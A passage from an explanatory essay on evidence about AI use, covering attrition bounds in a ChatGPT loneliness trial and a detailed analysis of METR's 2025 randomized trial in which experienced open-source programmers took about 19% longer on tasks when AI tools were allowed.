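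The requirements also differed between groups, since only people with a voice account had to hold ten spoken conversations. A shy person might have finished the trial with a text account but not with a voice account. If shy people are lonelier than average, their absence would make the voice groups look less lonely. A parent without privacy in a crowded flat might also have given up on the voice account, which could bias the comparison the other way. Data from the 981 people who finished cannot show which kind of person was missing more often.

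Fang and colleagues give only the total number of dropouts. Counts for each group, which Peng and colleagues reported for their Copilot experiment, would help. The timing also matters, because people who dropped out before receiving an account cannot have unbalanced the groups, though their absence still makes the finishers less typical of the people recruited.

Dropout was probably similar across the groups, because all of them were asked to use a chatbot for five minutes a day and fill in the same questionnaires. In the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, where one group had much more to do each day, dropout rates differed by nine percentage points. A gap that large is unlikely here, but the effects are so small that even a slight imbalance in dropout could produce them.

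### The worst case

Researchers can calculate how much harm missing people could do without guessing why they left. Suppose each group lost 61% of its members. Its true average is then

$$0.39 \times \text{finishers' average} + 0.61 \times \text{missing people's average}$$

Participants who finished had an average loneliness score of about 2.14 at the end of the month, on a scale from 1 to 4. The missing participants' scores are unknown. If all of them would have scored 1, the whole group's average would be 1.44. If all of them would have scored 4, it would be 3.28. These worst-case bounds are 1.84 points apart, which is 61% of the scale's 3-point range.

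The difference between two groups depends on two uncertain averages. If speakers who finished were 0.04 points less lonely than typists who finished, the true effect of voice on loneliness could be anything from a 1.86-point fall to a 1.83-point rise.

These extremes are unrealistic because they require everyone who left one group to have the highest possible loneliness score and everyone who left the other to have the lowest. Hardly any study with effects this small could pass such a test. Otis and colleagues lost only 3% of the business owners in their Kenya study, and even that loss would leave each group's average uncertain by 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

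A more useful calculation asks how different the missing people would have to be for the result to vanish. The finishers' difference counts for 39% of the total and the missing people's for 61%, so the two cancel when the missing people differ by

$$0.04 \times \frac{0.39}{0.61} \approx 0.025$$

points in the opposite direction. Missing speakers would need to be only 0.025 points lonelier than missing typists. This would happen if one missing speaker in five gave a one-step lonelier answer to one of the eight questions. No survey of human moods can rule that out.

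The result remains uncertain even under milder assumptions than the worst case. If the missing people's average in each group was within 0.2 points of the finishers' average, the true effect of voice on loneliness could still be anything from a fall of about 0.29 points to a rise of about 0.21. Even that assumption seems generous to the trial, since 0.2 points is only about a quarter of a standard deviation. To be sure that voice reduced loneliness at all, we would have to assume that the two averages differed by less than about 0.03 points in every group.

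### Lee's narrower bounds

The economist David Lee proposed a method that gives much narrower bounds but requires one assumption. The bounds apply to people who would have finished the trial in either group, because only those people can be properly compared across the two groups.

The assumption is that assignment affects staying in only one direction. For example, a voice account might make some people quit who would have stayed with text, but it must not also make others stay who would have quit with text. Everyone who finished with a voice account would then also have finished with a text account. Those who finished with text would include both people who would have finished with either account and some who would have quit if given voice.

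The number of extras follows from the completion rates. Suppose 850 people received each version, and 340 typists and 306 speakers finished. The text group then has 34 extras, a tenth of its finishers. Nobody knows which people they are, so Lee's method compares the typists with the speakers twice, first leaving out the 34 loneliest typists and then leaving out the 34 least lonely instead. The true effect lies between the two results, apart from chance error.

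Given the spread of scores at the start of this trial, removing the tenth of typists with the highest or lowest scores shifts the typists' average by about 0.15 points. If speakers who finished were 0.04 points less lonely than typists, Lee's bounds would run from a 0.19-point fall in loneliness to a 0.11-point rise. This range is about a twelfth as wide as the worst-case bounds, but it still includes zero.

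When equal numbers finish, there are no extras to remove, and both bounds equal the difference between the finishers in the two groups. But the numbers have to match very closely. If 340 typists and 333 speakers finished, removing seven typists with the highest possible loneliness score would lower the text group's average by 0.04 points, enough to wipe out the result. Lee's method can also use what researchers knew about people beforehand, such as their starting loneliness, which would narrow the bounds somewhat.

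The assumption that voice access affects dropout in only one direction is doubtful here. A voice account could easily cause people who are embarrassed to speak to a machine to drop out, while helping to retain people who find typing tedious. If 50 people left because of it and 50 others stayed who would otherwise have left, the completion rates would match and Lee's method would remove nobody, yet the groups would contain different kinds of people. The method suits trials in which one option is plainly more burdensome than the other, and it's not obvious which option was more burdensome for ChatGPT users.

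Readers can't calculate Lee's bounds for this trial because Fang and colleagues haven't published the completion rate for each of its nine groups. They could do so without running another experiment.

### What the finishers' data support

If the losses were similar across the groups, the October result is useful evidence about people who keep to a routine of about five minutes a day. Whether they typed or spoke, and whether the voice was warm or reserved, probably made little difference to their average loneliness over a month. The result is not evidence about people who stopped using their accounts.

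The trial provides stronger evidence about behaviour recorded by the software. OpenAI's servers log messages from everyone with an account, including people who never answer a questionnaire, so researchers could compare how much each group used ChatGPT from the first day until they quit, without needing bounds. However, the published averages of minutes per day cover only people who finished the trial. Fang and colleagues also report that both the people and the AI behaved differently in conversations across conditions, even though the four scores did not differ.

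The link between heavy use and worse outcomes is still a correlation, and the exclusions make it harder to interpret. Because the researchers removed people who sent few messages or missed days, the analysis compares heavy users with people who kept up a modest daily habit. It includes almost nobody who lost interest, so it can't show how people fare when they stop using the chatbot.

A longer study suggests that loneliness and using chatbots for company may each increase the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and asked about their use of chatbots for company. According to PsyPost, people who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to report using chatbots this way more four months later, and people who increased their use then tended to report more isolation.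 The researchers accounted for events such as a breakup or a move, which could have explained both.

The harmful effect of chatbot use appeared when the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected. So the evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. If the same was true of the ChatGPT trial, at least some of its heavy users were talking to the chatbot more because they already felt worse.

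That study did not assign chatbot use at random, so it cannot settle the matter. It also lost many participants, with 979 of 2,149 (46%) completing all four surveys. That is still a larger share over a year than the ChatGPT trial kept over four weeks, though the surveys took much less effort than daily conversations.

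## METR's 2025 trial: experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI

METR timed experienced programmers on real tasks from projects they already knew. This avoided problems with the company trials of Copilot, which counted pull requests that people can split or pad, and with the lab experiments, which timed programmers on code they had never seen. Between February and June 2025, 16 programmers completed 246 tasks, and METR used a simulated coin toss to decide whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers believed that AI had saved them about a fifth of their time.

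The result applies to the tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues report that most of the tasks date from February and March of that year. The programmers mainly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agents of late 2026 can do far more on their own. By February 2026, METR (2026) already thought developers were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier, though its second trial could not reliably measure how much.

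### Sixteen programmers and their own to-do lists

METR looked for people who contributed regularly to large open-source projects. It selected about 20 of the 51 who filled in a first survey, based on how well they knew their project and whether they had time to take part. Several left early for reasons unrelated to the study. METR also excluded three during the trial, two because their projects had paused development and one for repeatedly using AI when the rules forbade it.

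The 16 programmers whose work counted toward the results had spent an average of five years on their projects and made about 1,500 commits each. The projects included scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the programming language Haskell. On average, a project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

Each programmer listed tasks they already wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, ideally in pieces of two hours or less. For each task, they forecast how long it would take without AI and how long it would take if they made the best use of AI they could. METR tossed its simulated coin after they had recorded both forecasts. It had used a slightly different method of random assignment for 25 early tasks, but excluding those changes the measured slowdown only from 19% to 20%.

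On tasks with AI access, programmers could use any AI tool or none. METR paid for Cursor and gave everyone a half-hour training call on how to use it. In Cursor, a programmer can ask a model questions about the code or tell it to search the project, edit files and run commands. On tasks without AI access, programmers could use ordinary search engines but no generative AI, including the kind that completes a line as they type.

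METR paid the programmers $150 an hour. It decided against a bonus for each finished task, which might have tempted them to split their work into smaller tasks or lower their standards. Hourly pay gave them no reason to hurry, but that was equally true with and without AI.

The programmers worked through their task lists in any order and usually recorded their screens. They submitted each finished task as a pull request, then reported how many minutes they had worked before and after its review. The reported time included only active work, not time spent waiting for a reviewer. If a task was still unreviewed when the study ended, Becker and colleagues filled in the average time after review for tasks of the same type, 15 minutes with AI and 9 without. The slowdown stayed between 14% and 23% even when they assumed an hour for one type and zero for the other.

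Attrition in this trial mostly involved tasks rather than people. Programmers left 7 tasks without AI and 6 tasks with AI unfinished, and they deliberately dropped another 24. These make up about 13% of all tasks, whereas the ChatGPT trial lost 61% of its participants. Becker and colleagues do not report how many of the 24 dropped tasks were in each condition. The programmers completed 136 tasks with AI and 110 without. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten, but it could also arise if programmers tended to abandon hard tasks when they couldn't use AI. The remaining tasks without AI would then be easier, making AI look worse than it was. The programmers said this hadn't happened, and METR's own check of the dropped tasks found no sign of it.

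### Why METR randomized tasks

Some programmers work faster than others, and some projects take longer. Suppose typical times vary between people by about 30%. If METR had given AI to eight programmers and withheld it from the other eight, the two groups would typically have differed by about 15% by chance, nearly as much as the 19% slowdown it found. Adjusting for forecasts of each task's length would have removed some of that gap, but not necessarily all of it.

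Because tasks were randomized individually, every programmer worked both with and without AI. A slow programmer therefore lengthens both sets of times and hardly affects the difference between them. METR later considered assigning each programmer to work only with AI or only without it, but noted that such a trial would have less statistical power, meaning a smaller chance of detecting a real effect.

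Because the trial randomized tasks rather than people, one person's tasks can influence each other. Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, points out that programmers chose the order of their work, so tiredness or practice from one task could carry over to the next. He also objects to calling the study a randomized controlled trial, because all 16 people worked under both conditions and there was no separate control group. The 110 tasks without AI do serve as a control group, but they are less independent of the other 136 than if different people had done them. The trial also can't show what happens to people who use AI for everything for months, since every participant kept switching back to working without it.

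Fixing the tasks beforehand avoided the counting problem in the company trials. The trial measured the total time spent on each task, regardless of how many pull requests or lines of code it took.

The forecasts also give the researchers a trustworthy measure of difficulty, because the programmers made them before the coin toss, so having or lacking AI can't have influenced them. Adjusting for the forecasts is therefore safe, whereas adjusting for minutes of ChatGPT use, as Fang and colleagues did in March 2025, was not. But the jobs on the list weren't chosen at random. A programmer who dreaded doing a job by hand could leave it off, so the trial didn't measure AI's effect on jobs of that kind.

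### From minutes to 19%

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with the regression

$$\log T = \alpha + \beta A + \delta \log F + \varepsilon$$

where *T* is the time a task took, *A* is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and *F* is the forecast of the time it would take without AI. The last term, ε, covers everything else that made the task quicker or slower than expected. The logarithms suit tasks that range from a few minutes to many hours, because they turn differences into ratios. Going from 10 minutes to 12 counts the same as going from 100 to 120.

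Take two tasks with the same forecast, one with AI access and one without. Their expected logarithms differ by β, so their times differ by a factor of $e^{\beta}$. An outside reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, puts β at 0.174 with a standard deviation of 0.080, which here plays the part of the standard error. The slowdown is then

$$e^{0.174} - 1 \approx 0.19$$

or 19%. For the confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.174 gives a range from 0.017 to 0.331. Converting each end in the same way gives 2% and 39%, the interval that METR reports. It extends a little further above 19% than below because the conversion stretches larger values more.

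If AI made no difference, a result at least this far from zero would occur about 3 times in 100. That meets the usual standard of significance, 5 in 100, but not by much.

Recht explains that in the model, the time a task takes equals the forecast time multiplied by a constant, which depends on whether AI is available, and by a random factor. He objects that the model uses the same constant for everybody. That is a simplification, but the 19% can still serve as an average over people AI sped up and people it slowed down.

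The estimate is an intention-to-treat effect, meaning that it measures the effect of access to AI, which programmers could choose not to use. METR's staff and contractors examined a sample of the screen recordings. Programmers didn't prompt an AI model in 16% of the recordings with AI access, and they used AI in 3 of the 54 without it. If those rates held for all the tasks, access raised use by about 78 percentage points. Dividing 0.174 (the natural log of 1.19) by 0.78, as in the Copilot trials, gives 0.22, or about 25% more time on the tasks where access led to use. This figure is rough, partly because the 16% leaves out autocomplete, which the programmers used on most tasks with AI access.

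### Why the raw difference was 34%

Dividing the average time with AI by the average time without it gives a slowdown of 34%, not 19%. Random assignment happened to give the AI condition slightly harder tasks, which distorts this comparison. Before assignment, the programmers had forecast that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes each without AI, compared with 106 for the others. A difference that large could easily arise by chance in a sample of 246 tasks (p = 0.28).

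Becker and colleagues attribute the difference between 34% and 19% to this imbalance. It probably isn't the whole story. The forecasts differ by a factor of about 1.09, and

$$\frac{1.34}{1.09} \approx 1.23$$

which would still leave a slowdown of 23%. The remaining few points presumably come from the logarithms, which reduce the influence of the longest tasks. One task that drags on for ten hours can shift an average of 110 tasks by several minutes, but it counts for much less on a logarithmic scale.

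Both calculations show a slowdown with AI, as do three other versions of the regression that Becker and colleagues tried. The adjusted figure, which is the smaller of the two, is the better one to quote because it uses information about difficulty that the raw ratio leaves out.

### What 16 people can establish

The trial included 246 tasks but only 16 programmers, five of whom supplied 112 of the tasks. Each programmer completed between two and 28 tasks. Reinhart (2025), in *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, sets the public data as an exercise for statistics students and suggests a hierarchical model, which estimates the average effect of AI for the group while letting the effect differ from person to person.

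METR randomly assigned AI use by task rather than by person, so tasks are the right units for estimating how AI affected these 16 programmers' work. Repeated measurements of the same person are therefore less of a problem here than they seem to have been in the March analysis of the ChatGPT trial. Becker and colleagues also got a similar result when they allowed for differences in average speed between programmers.

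A reader who wants to know about other programmers faces more uncertainty. Suppose the true effect varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, so that AI costs some people 40% more time while others roughly break even. A sample of 16 then adds its own error of 0.2 divided by the square root of 16, or 0.05. The combined standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.080^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.094$$

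and the interval widens to between 1% less time and 43% more. So even moderate differences between people would be enough to bring zero within the range for experienced open-source programmers in general. Treating the 16 as a random sample of that population is generous in any case, since METR found some of them through its own professional contacts.

When the effect is estimated separately for each programmer, 12 of the 16 were slower with AI. This suggests the average slowdown doesn't depend on one or two people, but each estimate is based on very few tasks. For a typical programmer, with eight tasks in one condition and seven in the other, an estimated slowdown of 19% would have an interval from roughly 37% less time with AI to more than twice as much.

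*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates how far the result carries over to other settings, assuming that the effect of AI varies between trials about as much as effects do in collections of medical and economic trials. On that assumption, the probability that AI slows people down on average across such settings is only 72% to 79%, and a new trial could easily find that AI halves the time taken or doubles it. One trial can't reveal how much results vary between trials, so these numbers depend heavily on the assumption. They still show why a sound measurement of 16 people is weak evidence about programmers at large. Becker and colleagues themselves say they have no evidence that AI slows down most developers.

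### One 100-minute task

The table applies the trial's averages to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Change in time | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 |
| Measured result | +19% (2% to 39%) | 119 (102 to 139) |

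For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to take 76 minutes with it, but they took 119. After the study, they believed such a task had taken them about 80 minutes.

The outside forecasts came from 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists. METR described the projects, the participants and the design to them and offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate answer. The trial was still under way, so METR didn't know the result either. The forecasters disagreed widely about the size of the benefit but much less about its direction. The middle half of the economists expected AI to reduce the time taken by between 26% and 56%. None of the machine learning specialists forecast a slowdown, and the most pessimistic expected no change.

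The evidence that the programmers misjudged AI's effect on their speed is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. On the logarithmic scale, the measured effect is about two standard errors from zero and five from the programmers' later estimate. Even if the true effect was zero, the 16 programmers were wrong by 20 percentage points on average.

In an account of how it presented the study, METR (2025) says it considered leading with the programmers' misjudgement of how AI affected their speed, which it thought more likely to hold in other settings than the slowdown itself. It decided this would understate a result it had properly measured, so it titled its main chart to emphasize the slowdown. Most of the public argument was then about the slowdown.

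### Reporting minutes and judging the benefit

The 19% figure is based on how long the programmers said they had worked. On the tasks where Becker and colleagues could compare these reports with screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% by reported time and 25% by recording length. Small errors in the reported times wouldn't bias the result unless programmers exaggerated more in one condition than the other, and the close match suggests they didn't. The check is imperfect because the programmers also decided when to start and stop recording.

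So the same programmers reported their time accurately enough but misjudged the benefit of AI. In Complex Systems' *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, host Patrick McKenzie suggests that programmers lose track of time when absorbed in their work, and that AI changed how well they could recall their hours. The recordings are evidence against that explanation, at least for the minutes the programmers wrote down after each task.

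A programmer who has just spent 119 minutes on a task with AI can read that time off a clock. To judge how much AI helped, they also have to estimate how long the task would have taken without it, because nobody did it that way. If it would have taken 100 minutes but they guess 150, they will think AI saved 31 minutes when it added 19.

The programmers' written forecasts, taken together, should have made them suspicious. The overall average of two hours per task and the 34% raw difference imply that tasks without AI took about 100 minutes, close to the forecast of 106. Tasks with AI took about 135 minutes, roughly 50% longer than the forecast of 87.

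No single programmer could see that pattern clearly, however, because individual task times vary too much. A standard error of 0.080 from 136 tasks with AI and 110 without implies that times scatter around the regression's predictions by a factor of almost 1.9. About a third of the tasks that typically take 100 minutes would therefore take less than 54 minutes or more than 186. A programmer with 15 tasks can't reliably tell a 20% saving from a 19% loss, even with perfect records and the right formula. Detecting the difference required the whole group's tasks and random assignment.

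This helps to explain why the programmers could be mistaken, but not why their errors favored AI. Random errors would have led some to think AI had slowed them down and others to think it had helped. Their average estimate of a 20% time saving must come from something the 16 had in common, such as their initial expectations.

METR's question about AI's overall benefit was cruder than its questions about time. Before the coin toss, the programmers had made two time forecasts for each task. The final survey asked for one number for the whole study: 2 if AI had made them twice as fast, 0.5 if it had made them half as fast, and 1 if it had changed nothing. The exit interviews took place from a day to about six weeks after the last task. Becker and colleagues averaged the 16 answers, giving more weight to people who had completed more tasks. The small change from 24% to 20% is therefore poor evidence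 that the programmers learned anything from the experience, since the first figure summarizes hundreds of specific forecasts and the second summarizes 16 overall impressions.

The programmers overestimated how much time AI would save them overall, but they judged individual tasks better. Their forecasts were fairly closely related to actual times, with a correlation of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, so they could tell a long job from a short one under either condition. They also had some sense of where AI would help. It did not slow them down on tasks where they had forecast savings of a third of the time or more, but it did on tasks where they had expected to save less.

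In the interview with Complex Systems, Becker calls such self-reports "unreliable" but, given the size of the experiment, does not conclude that people always overrate AI. His reading fits the evidence so far better, because the freelancers who tested Copilot in 2022 had underestimated its benefit. Subtracting a fixed amount from people's estimates would have made METR's figure more accurate and the earlier one less accurate.

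AI companies could ask their researchers how much AI speeds up their work and use the answers to judge how fast the technology is advancing. Becker thinks the trial gives reason to put little confidence in such answers. A company would get better data by asking staff how long each task took, but only if it randomly chose which tasks they did with AI.

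## What caused the slowdown: the tools, the setting or the experiment

METR's programmers could choose not to use AI even on tasks randomly assigned to allow it, so anyone who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped using it. An explanation of the 19% slowdown therefore has to cover both why AI helped so little and why the programmers kept using it.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes in the first version of their paper. A revision two weeks later added one more, the possibility that programmers who rely heavily on AI had declined to take part. They used surveys, exit interviews, screen recordings and comparisons between groups of tasks to sort the causes as follows.

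| Verdict | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Likely to contribute (5) | Over-optimism about AI; familiarity with the code; large and complex projects; unreliable output; unwritten knowledge about the project |
| Unclear (10) | Overuse of AI because of the experiment; untypical tasks; AI widening the scope of tasks; order of tasks; who agreed to take part; preferring ease to speed; poor first drafts; below-average skill with AI; waiting for AI; not getting the best out of the models |
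| Unlikely (6) | Unfamiliar editor; cheating or too little use of AI; unfinished tasks; the way METR measured time; the choice of statistical method; outdated models |

The trial was too small to settle most of these questions, as Becker and colleagues stress. The standard error for all 246 tasks was 0.080 on the logarithmic scale. If we split the tasks in half and compare AI's effect in each half, the standard error of the difference doubles to 0.16. The difference would then be statistically significant only if it were at least as large as the difference between no effect and a 37% slowdown. So when Becker and colleagues report a "similar" slowdown in two groups, the true effects could still differ a lot.

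### Five causes with some support

Over-optimism is the only one of the five factors that explains why the programmers kept using AI. They expected it to save time and believed afterwards that it had, so they had no reason to stop. The trial didn't test whether better information would have changed their behaviour. But AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings, so they might have avoided the slowdown by using it only for those tasks.

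The programmers may also have liked AI because it made the work easier. One told METR that tasks with AI "felt like less effort", and 69% of the group kept using Cursor after the trial. Ease can be a good reason to accept slower work, but people who think they are saving a fifth of their time don't know they are working more slowly.

The other four causes concern how much help AI could give. Before random assignment, programmers rated their experience with each type of task and how much documentation they would need. Becker and colleagues report that AI slowed people more on familiar types of task and on those that needed little documentation. They call this moderate evidence, which seems too strong a label because METR collected the ratings for only the later half of the tasks. With that few ratings, a gap between groups would be statistically significant only if it were about as large as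 the difference between no effect and a 56% slowdown.

The paper also describes its documentation ratings inconsistently. Programmers rated a task 3 if they could do it from memory, yet the paper classes ratings above 2 as high need for documentation. This is probably a wording error, but if METR did sort the tasks that way, the documentation result is the opposite of the one reported.

The programmers' comments fit the idea that familiarity matters. One had never used Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when someone saves or shares code, and thought the task would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another maintained a very specialized part of a project and saw no way for an AI agent to do better there.

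The effects of project size and unwritten knowledge are harder to separate from the effect of familiarity with the code. A programmer who has spent five years on a million lines of code knows many things that nobody has written down. One participant compared AI to a new contributor who edits the wrong places. Another described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions, which the model couldn't have known. The evidence on project size consists mostly of comments like these and a loose comparison with experiments on small, new programs, which also used different people, tools and tasks.

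The evidence on unreliable output is more direct. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated, not counting three people who used their own subscriptions. After rejecting a change, some tried another prompt and others gave up. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting the result and writing the code by hand.

A low acceptance rate isn't enough to make a tool slow, since a good suggestion can pay for several bad ones. If each attempt takes *c* minutes to request, wait for and check, an accepted suggestion saves *s* minutes of work, and programmers accept a share *p*, then AI saves time only when

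$$p \times s > c, \quad \text{or} \quad s > \frac{c}{p}$$

With *p* at 0.44, an accepted suggestion has to save about 2.3 times the time an attempt takes to break even. If an attempt takes five minutes, each success must save more than 11. That is easy when the programmer would otherwise spend an hour reading unfamiliar code, and much harder when they could write the change in ten minutes.

Checking and fixing AI-written code also reduces the time it saves. All the programmers said they had to modify the code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Three quarters read every line. This care suits projects with strict standards.

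### Where the time went

METR had people label 143 hours of screen recordings, noting what the programmer was doing to within about ten seconds. METR excluded recordings with faults, forbidden AI use or a large mismatch with the reported time, which left 74, including 44 from tasks with AI. On tasks with AI, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code, reading and searching for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts and were idle somewhat more often.

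For the 100-minute task that took 119 minutes with AI, those shares would come to about 11 minutes of reviewing and 5 of waiting. Those 16 minutes are less than the 19 lost, even before counting whatever time AI saved on coding and searching, so reviewing and waiting can't account for the whole slowdown. Prompting and idle time must also have contributed, and extra testing may have too.

The 4% may understate the time lost to waiting, because watching the AI work and doing something unrelated had separate labels. One programmer said he spent time on Twitter while the AI generated code, and someone who does that may not return as soon as it finishes. The recordings are also not a fair sample, because the labellers began with the shorter ones and many programmers didn't record small changes after a review.

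Domenic Denicola, who maintains jsdom, a JavaScript project of about a million lines that reproduces much of a web browser, described his part in the trial on domenic.me. He completed 19 tasks over five weeks of weekends, nine of them with AI. Two of those nine took far longer than he had forecast. One took 4 hours 7 minutes instead of 30 minutes, and the other took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of an hour. Together they took more than a quarter of his recorded time.

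The second task was to write many tests for known faults. The agent had plenty of examples in neighbouring folders, but it kept failing to follow the project's conventions, such as linking each test to the fault it covered. Denicola refined his instructions until it could write three or four acceptable tests in a row. Then it would go wrong again, and he had to restart it with the same instructions.

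Models also did poorly at translating web standards, the detailed documents that define how browsers should behave, into code, which Denicola had expected to be easy for them. They seemed to rely on their training data, some of it outdated, rather than the standards themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a constant that wasn't in the standard, and responded with a justification when he objected.

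He found AI more engaging on repetitive work because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game, but he didn't think it was faster. He wasn't surprised to learn that AI had slowed him down even though it had felt helpful. His account is one person's experience, written after he learned the result, but it shows how a programmer could lose hours without any single delay seeming serious.

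### The factory at Hawthorne

People may also have worked differently because they knew they were being studied, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. The name comes from Western Electric's Hawthorne telephone factory near Chicago, where engineers began varying the lighting in 1924 to see whether it affected output. According to the story in many textbooks, output rose with every change, even when the lights got dimmer, because the workers were responding to the attention.

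The original data, which most experts thought were lost, don't support the story. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was there Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found the records in two archives. The engineers always changed the lights on a Sunday, and output jumped on the Monday, but it jumped just as much on Mondays when the lighting had stayed the same. Output also fell when experiments stopped for the summer, but it also fell in rooms that were no longer part of the experiment.

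Levitt and List did find weaker signs of an effect. By one estimate, output was 3 to 4% higher during experiments, but the gap disappeared when they adjusted for month and room. Workers also responded slightly more to changes in artificial light, which the engineers controlled, than to changes in daylight.

Other research on the Hawthorne effect is mixed. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covered 19 studies designed to measure the effect, all but one in health research. Twelve found a statistically significant effect of some kind. The 14 studies with yes-or-no outcomes gave a combined odds ratio of 1.17 (95% confidence interval: 1.06 to 1.30), which would raise the share of people showing a behaviour from 50% to about 54%. But the studies ranged from interviews with voters before an election to observations of health workers, and the reviewers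 concluded that there is no single Hawthorne effect.

They also noticed that researchers mostly bring up the Hawthorne effect after an unexpected or disappointing result. METR's result was unexpected, so the label alone explains little. It is more useful to ask how knowing about the study could have changed the programmers' behavior, and whether that change would have affected tasks with AI differently from tasks without it.

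### Being watched, guessing the aim and overusing the tool

METR couldn't blind its trial the way a drug trial can with a placebo, because programmers know whether they are using AI. They could therefore have adjusted their behaviour.

The most obvious influence is being watched. METR asked for screen recordings of every task, and Denicola wrote that they kept him from drifting to other things. If the recordings made everyone 10% quicker under both conditions, the comparison would still be fair. In *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022) describe a trial in which being watched may have affected both groups. They tested posters and pamphlets about flu vaccination, and vaccination rose in practices with and without them, although public health data showed a decline elsewhere.

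Being recorded would bias METR's result only if it sped up work more in one condition than in the other. That is possible, because a programmer can keep going when writing code by hand but sometimes has to wait when using an agent. Suppose recording cut the time for tasks without AI by 10% and made no difference to tasks with AI. A task that took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it would then have taken 111 and 119 minutes unrecorded, a slowdown of 7% instead of 19%. METR has no unrecorded tasks for comparison, so it can't rule this out.

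Programmers might also have tried harder on tasks without AI to show that they didn't need it. Social scientists call this the John Henry effect, after the steel driver in American folklore who raced a steam drill. Programmers might instead have resented having to do without AI and worked more slowly, which would have made AI look better.

People in a study may also guess what the researchers hope to find and try to produce it. In the instructions, which Becker and colleagues reprint, METR told programmers that it wanted to know when AI might greatly speed up AI research. METR also criticized benchmarks as artificial, so a reader could have taken it for either an enthusiast or a sceptic. The programmers expected AI to help, so if they wanted to please anyone, they would more likely have made AI look fast, but the trial found that AI slowed them down. This is only a reasonable guess, because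 METR's list of exit questions includes none about what the programmers thought it hoped to find.

The most serious of these possibilities is that programmers may have overused AI because it was the tool under test. METR told them to use AI as much or as little as they found helpful, whereas the ChatGPT trial required daily use. But METR also trained them on Cursor, asked for notes on how they used AI and occasionally emailed tips for using it better. Several programmers said taking part had sometimes led them to use AI in unproductive ways.

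After the trial, METR asked the developers whether they had used AI as normal, experimented with it or used it as much as possible. Those who said they used it as normal were also slowed down, which is evidence that overuse was not the whole cause. In Becker and colleagues' paper, a chart caption describes a greater slowdown among the other developers, while the summary table calls the slowdown similar. Both descriptions could fit if the difference is too uncertain to interpret. "As normal" is also a vague answer, because most of the developers had never used Cursor before.

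AI may also have enlarged the tasks. Programmers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast task time when they could use AI, though this could be chance (p = 0.16). One said he made tedious improvements that he would otherwise have skipped. If such additions were useful, part of the slowdown was time spent on worthwhile extra work. But programmers who said AI had enlarged their tasks were slowed down less than the others.

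METR found 3 cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings, and at least one was apparently accidental. Cheating at that rate would barely change the result, but a programmer who meant to cheat could have left the recorder off. Among programmers who used similar editors under both conditions, AI still slowed the work by 24%, so switching to Cursor was probably not the cause of the slowdown.

Few tasks went unfinished, and programmers who finished everything they had committed to were slowed by 21%. That figure excludes the 24 tasks that programmers deliberately dropped, 11 of them because they proved too hard. METR checked the dropped tasks using its own judgement and the programmers' explanations, so a small bias could remain.

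### Practice, luck and the order of tasks

The most common objection was that the programmers didn't know how to use the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, argued on his blog in July 2025 that AI tools take much longer to master than people expect, and that most participants were still early in that process.

Nate Rush replied for Becker and colleagues that earlier studies had found speedups among programmers with similar or less experience of their tools, so lack of practice doesn't explain why METR's result was different. More than 90% of the participants had used language models before, which outside reviewers had considered the important skill. According to a commenter on thezvi who had advised METR on the statistics, the expert forecasters had been told that only 25% of the programmers knew Cursor and still predicted a large speedup.

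The trial's data show no improvement with practice. Leaving out each programmer's first eight tasks with AI hardly changed the slowdown, and people with 30 to 50 hours of Cursor use did no better than beginners. Denicola had little experience with agents, but he thought METR's short training was enough and doubted that inexperience explained much of the slowdown.

In the first version of the paper, the only programmer listed with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked about 25% faster with AI. Many readers took this as a sign that programmers eventually get faster with practice. A second programmer, whom AI had slowed down, then told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. Becker and colleagues explain in a footnote to the revision that including him moves the estimate for experienced users from a 25% speedup to about zero.

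Rush acknowledged that two people can't show what hundreds of hours of practice would do. He also pointed out that someone who has relied on AI for a long time may have become slower without it, so a comparison could show a large speedup even if AI had not made them faster than they used to be.

Another participant, Quentin Anthony, had the best result of the 16, a 38% speedup, according to *On METR's AI Coding RCT*. Some programmers may really have benefited, but chance alone could produce the spread in results. Even if AI had slowed everyone by exactly 19%, individual estimates based on about 15 tasks each would vary so much that we would expect only about 11 of the 16 programmers to appear slower, and the luckiest to appear to have saved about a third of their time. METR found 12 who were slower and a best result of 38%.

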